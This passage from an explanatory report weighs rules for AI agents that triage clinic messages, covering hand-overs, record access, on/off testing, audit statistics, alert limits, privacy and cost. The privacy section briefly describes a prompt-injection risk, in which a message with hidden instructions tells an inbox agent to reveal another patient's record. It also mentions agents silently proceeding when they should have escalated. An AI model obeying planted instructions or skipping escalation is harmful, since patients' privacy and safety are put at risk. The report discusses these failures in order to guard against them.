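A less demanding rule would require the agent to keep a log and to attach a short statement to every ranking, such as "Routine. Medicines last updated in March 2025. Hospital records not available." CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a measure of how many sessions leave a complete trace. With a complete trace, an investigator could reconstruct what the agent had looked up before it ranked a patient.

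If the same warning appears beside most messages, staff will probably stop reading it. The warning also can't cover gaps that nobody knows about, such as unrecorded treatment at another hospital.

### Asking the patient or handing over

When a decisive fact is missing, a stricter rule would require the agent to ask the patient for it or pass the case to a person. The earlier calculation of what a fact is worth suggests that a fact is decisive if one possible answer would put the patient above the threshold for flagging and another would put them below it. For the fever message, whether the patient is being treated for cancer is decisive. This definition is an inference from decision theory, not an established legal test.

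CHAI advises developers to consider mistakes that a person would almost certainly not make, such as "silently proceeding when it should have paused to escalate". It wants phone agents to always escalate when there is a clinical red flag, so a developer could not tune them to escalate less in order to save staff time. CHAI's tests count a hand-over as a failure only if the agent failed at a task it should have managed, and not if a policy required the hand-over or the agent was uncertain or detected a danger. Counting every hand-over as a failure would give vendors a reason to make hand-overs rare.

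The duty takes staff time, and some patients will give up when software questions them. It also works only if the agent detects that information is missing. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) covers prompts about whether the available evidence is sufficient. The gain in safety depended on which AI model judged the answers. The main judge model rated 44% of one set of 120 answers unsafe, while a majority of the human reviewers considered only 6.7% unsafe. It flagged all of the answers that the humans considered unsafe, but a regulator who relied on it would have a poor idea of how much the duty had helped.

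Comparing two models' labels does not make up for missing patient context. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) warns against treating agreement between two models as a general reason to accept a label without review. Two models that read the same seven words about a fever both lack the patient's treatment history, so they may well agree on the wrong label.

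### Raising priority but not lowering it

An agent that lacks the required context could be allowed to raise a patient's priority but not to lower it, because a few words can be enough to reveal danger but are seldom enough to rule it out. It could mark "crushing chest pain" as an emergency immediately, but it could not mark a fever as routine without information on whether the patient was being treated for cancer. This rule is an inference from the evidence on missing information.

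Moving one patient up the queue makes others wait longer, so the rule also needs a time limit. For example, it could require a member of staff to read every message that the agent ranked without the required facts within four hours.

The clinic saves little work on those messages this way, though it may have bought the agent to save work. A cautious ranking can also cause harm if it leads directly to treatment, as when NEWS2's default oxygen scale encourages staff to give too much oxygen. A higher priority should mean that a person assesses the patient sooner, but it should not determine the treatment.

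### Testing with the record on and off

Before a clinic starts using an agent, a tester could run it on the same cases with and without access to the patient record, then again using records with outdated or missing entries. The tester would then compare how many urgent patients the agent rated too low in each run. If access makes no difference, the vendor can't present it as a safety feature. If access makes the results worse, it should stay off until the vendor fixes the problem.

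Researchers have used this method, but the case for making it a condition of sale is inferred from their results. Schriger and Ioannides, in *Evaluating the Safety of Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Triage Systems*, write that no standard safety framework exists for testing such systems before deployment. Their benchmark uses 60 scenarios to test how systems gather information and rank urgency. The closest measure in CHAI's framework, which covers decisions made with incomplete information, uses 537 questions about financial research.

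The correct answers must come from clinicians who have the full chart, or from what later happened to the patients. Otherwise the test would mark an agent wrong for using the record well. The tester should also keep the product's normal instructions, let it ask questions, and have someone answer them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed how much an exam format can change a model's advice.

The test needs many urgent cases. Basu and colleagues planned for about 150 hazards so that they could detect a difference of five percentage points in sensitivity between two tools. That is enough only if nearly all the changes in ratings go in the same direction. If access to patient context corrects the rating for 10% of urgent patients but makes it wrong for another 5%, the net gain is still five points, but a tester would need about 470 urgent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If hazards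 are as common as in Basu and colleagues' messages, finding that many would mean labelling about 5,700 messages, which would take one clinician 190 hours at two minutes each.

A small clinic can't do this, so the vendor or a shared laboratory would have to. The clinic could still run a smaller check on its own records. The Joint Commission and CHAI already advise health systems to ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether they can validate it locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*.

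### Checking the patients nobody flagged

A clinic can easily count its false alarms, because staff look into every alert. To find the urgent patients the agent missed, someone has to check patients who had no alert.

Let p be the share of unflagged requests that were in fact urgent. If staff check 600 of them at random, the chance of finding no urgent case is (1 − p)^600. This chance falls to 5% when

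p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) = 0.498%

If the 600 checks find no urgent case, the clinic can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.5%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of checks.

| Random checks, none urgent | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single urgent case among the 600 would raise the limit to about 0.8%.

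The 0.5% is a share of unflagged requests, not the share of urgent patients missed. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests and flags 2,000, of which 160 are urgent. Up to 40 of the 8,000 unflagged requests could also be urgent, so the agent's sensitivity could be as low as 160 out of 200, or 80%. If only 40 of the flagged requests were urgent, sensitivity could be as low as 50% with the same clean audit.

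*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed 600 conversations chosen at random from 20,000. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. The paper gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate across all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved such a risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean the chatbot failed in half of those. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

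An AI judge also searched the 20,000 conversations for suspicious ones, and clinicians reviewed those that Ash's separate safety filter had missed. They found three conversations about self-harm in which the chatbot had offered no crisis resources. A random sample of 600 had only about a 9% chance of including any of the three. A clinic should therefore use random checks to estimate the miss rate and a targeted search to find rare failures.

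At five minutes per check, 600 checks take 50 hours. A clinic with 20 unflagged messages a day would have to check every one for six weeks to reach that number. The reviewer needs information the agent didn't have, such as the chart, records of later hospital visits or what the patient says in a phone call, because a reviewer who only rereads the message would often repeat the agent's mistake.

Follow-up finds harm after the event, which is its main weakness. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends also recording near misses and having a plan for pausing a tool in an emergency. In a near miss, the agent might mark a chemotherapy patient as routine, but a nurse happens to recognise the patient's name. Patients are unlikely to report such events because they often don't know that AI was involved.

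### A limit on alerts

A clinic could also cap the number of alerts based on how many its staff can act on in time. Both settings that Basu and colleagues recommended send most messages for review, so neither helps a clinic that can deal urgently with only one in ten.

On its own, the limit would encourage vendors to miss more patients. If GPT-5.5 could raise only 100 alerts per 1,000 messages and its PPV stayed at 17%, it would find 17 of about 83 hazards. The clinic would then have to add staff, improve the agent's information or accept the misses. The limit therefore makes sense only if unflagged patients are also checked.

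A numerical limit is inferred from the evidence on alarm fatigue. The nearest accreditation rule is the Joint Commission's, which expects hospitals to document who may change an alarm's limits and who may switch it off. Clinics could do the same for an agent's thresholds.

### Should regulators judge only the results?

The information an agent uses matters only if it helps patients get timely care. A regulator could therefore set a maximum miss rate and a maximum waiting time for emergencies, and let vendors decide how to meet those limits.

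Good evidence supports this view, because access to patient context can make triage worse. A rule that required access to doctors' notes would have favoured the version of COMPOSER-LLM that missed most sepsis cases over the original score, which caught most of them. A list of required facts could also become outdated, or rule out an agent that does equally well by asking two good questions. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, already has a new framework that removes more than 700 requirements and focuses more on outcomes, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

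This argument is convincing where results are quick to measure, but general practice often lacks the data. Wessex LMCs' *HSSIB Investigation* reports that HSSIB could not determine the full extent of the risk in England's specialist advice services because national data do not reliably identify safety incidents in general practice. The providers HSSIB spoke to also could not show that they had completed required digital safety checks on the referral system. A poorly chosen measure can also hide danger. CHAI measures triage quality by the share of correct decisions, which does not separate under-triage from over-triage.

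A low average miss rate can hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose one in every 500 unflagged messages comes from a chemotherapy patient with a fever, and 40% of these patients need urgent care. An agent that missed every one of them would add only 0.08 percentage points to its miss rate, which could easily stay below 0.5%. Doctors already know about this danger, so oversight need not wait for an audit to find it. It seems most defensible to require access to a short list of facts for known, severe dangers and to apply a results standard to everything else. The on/off test belongs with the results standard because it measures whether access helps.

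### Privacy, delay, cost and thin records

More access means more data can leak. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026), writing about joint tests with its Korean counterpart, warns that agents can expose sensitive data in routine use, even without an attacker. Hospitals also find it hard to verify vendors' security and data practices, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026). An inbox agent also reads messages from outside the clinic, so someone could send one with hidden instructions to reveal another patient's record.

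A clinic can reduce these risks by giving the agent very little patient information. A separate program could check the record and answer a question about cancer treatment with only "yes", "no" or "unknown", so the language model would never receive the notes. CHAI also wants the limits of a patient's consent to travel with the data, so that a second agent must refuse a task the patient did not agree to. Some risk remains, since a "yes" reveals that the patient has cancer.

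An agent that relies on the record also needs a plan for when the record is unavailable. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranks being unprepared for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among the hazards for 2026 in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. During such a loss, the agent could still raise the priority of requests but not lower it.

Sentinel takes a minute and a half with record lookups, which hardly matters for an inbox that a clinic answers the next day but could matter on an emergency phone line. An agent should escalate an obvious emergency first and look up the record afterwards. When an agent has to ask the patient a question, a person should take over if no answer arrives by a set deadline, because the patient may take hours to reply.

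Cost is a stronger objection to requiring record access. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, says they have limited IT, stretched compliance teams and little bargaining power with vendors. If a rule banned every agent without access to records, short-staffed centres might be left with an unsorted inbox instead of a safer agent. Regulators could avoid this by making vendors pay for the main tests and by letting small clinics use agents without record access if those agents ask questions and never lower a patient's priority.

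Some patients' records contain little information. Of the Medicaid patients in Basu and colleagues' study, 38% had no clinic visit during the period covered by the data, typically 22 months, although 77% of all the patients had been to an emergency department. An agent that treats a blank record as a sign of good health will under-triage such patients. Requiring the agent to ask questions or hand over the case would protect them, but they would face more questions and sometimes a longer wait. Clinics should audit triage results for these patients separately, because good results for people with full records could hide worse results for this group.

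### One clinic's inbox agent

Suppose a clinic's agent reads only the message and marks it "emergency", "today" or "routine". It treats "I have a fever and feel tired" as a mild complaint and marks all 1,000 such messages routine. Staff read routine messages after three days. As before, 39 of the senders need urgent care, including 20 of the 50 who are on chemotherapy. The table shows what each requirement would change if the clinic adopted it alone, assuming the record is correct and the agent uses it.

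| Requirement | Effect on the 1,000 fever messages |
|---|---|
| Minimum set of facts | The agent marks the 50 chemotherapy patients as emergencies, including 20 who are urgent |
| Statement of what is missing | The ranking stays the same, but a nurse who reads the statement may check the record |
| Ask or hand over | If 90% of chemotherapy patients say yes, the agent marks 45 as emergencies, including 18 who are urgent |
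| No lowering without context | All 1,000 go into "today", so staff read all 39 urgent messages that day |
| On/off test | The clinic learns before buying that the agent finds none of the 39 without the record and 20 with it |
| Follow-up of unflagged patients | A random check of 600 finds about 23 urgent cases, so the clinic has to change the agent |
| Limit on alerts | The ranking stays the same, but the vendor can't solve the problem by marking everyone as an emergency |

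Only the minimum set, the duty to ask and the ban on lowering directly change how the agent ranks these patients. The ban protects the most people, but "today" may be too slow for a chemotherapy patient with a fever. Adding the duty to ask solves most of this problem, because the agent would then mark 45 patients as emergencies. The other 955 would stay in "today", including the remaining 21 urgent patients.

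If the question works that well, access to the record would speed up care for only two additional urgent patients. If only half of the chemotherapy patients mention their treatment, that number rises to ten. A clinic should therefore measure how often its patients answer correctly before deciding it can do without the record.

A more independent agent needs stricter rules. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) says health systems should adjust an agent's autonomy carefully. Its example, a phone agent, handles more than 140,000 calls a month with no clinician present, but only for a narrow range of tasks. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a set of governance notes, pairs inbox triage with periodic human review, which could come too late for a patient whose message waits three days.

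If the agent also tells patients that they don't need an appointment, staff may never read the message. Even a correct list of medicines would not make that safe for the fever patients, because 19 of the 950 who are not on chemotherapy still need urgent care. That rate of 2% is four times the limit that a clean audit of 600 would support, so the agent should not turn these patients away based on the message and the medicines list.
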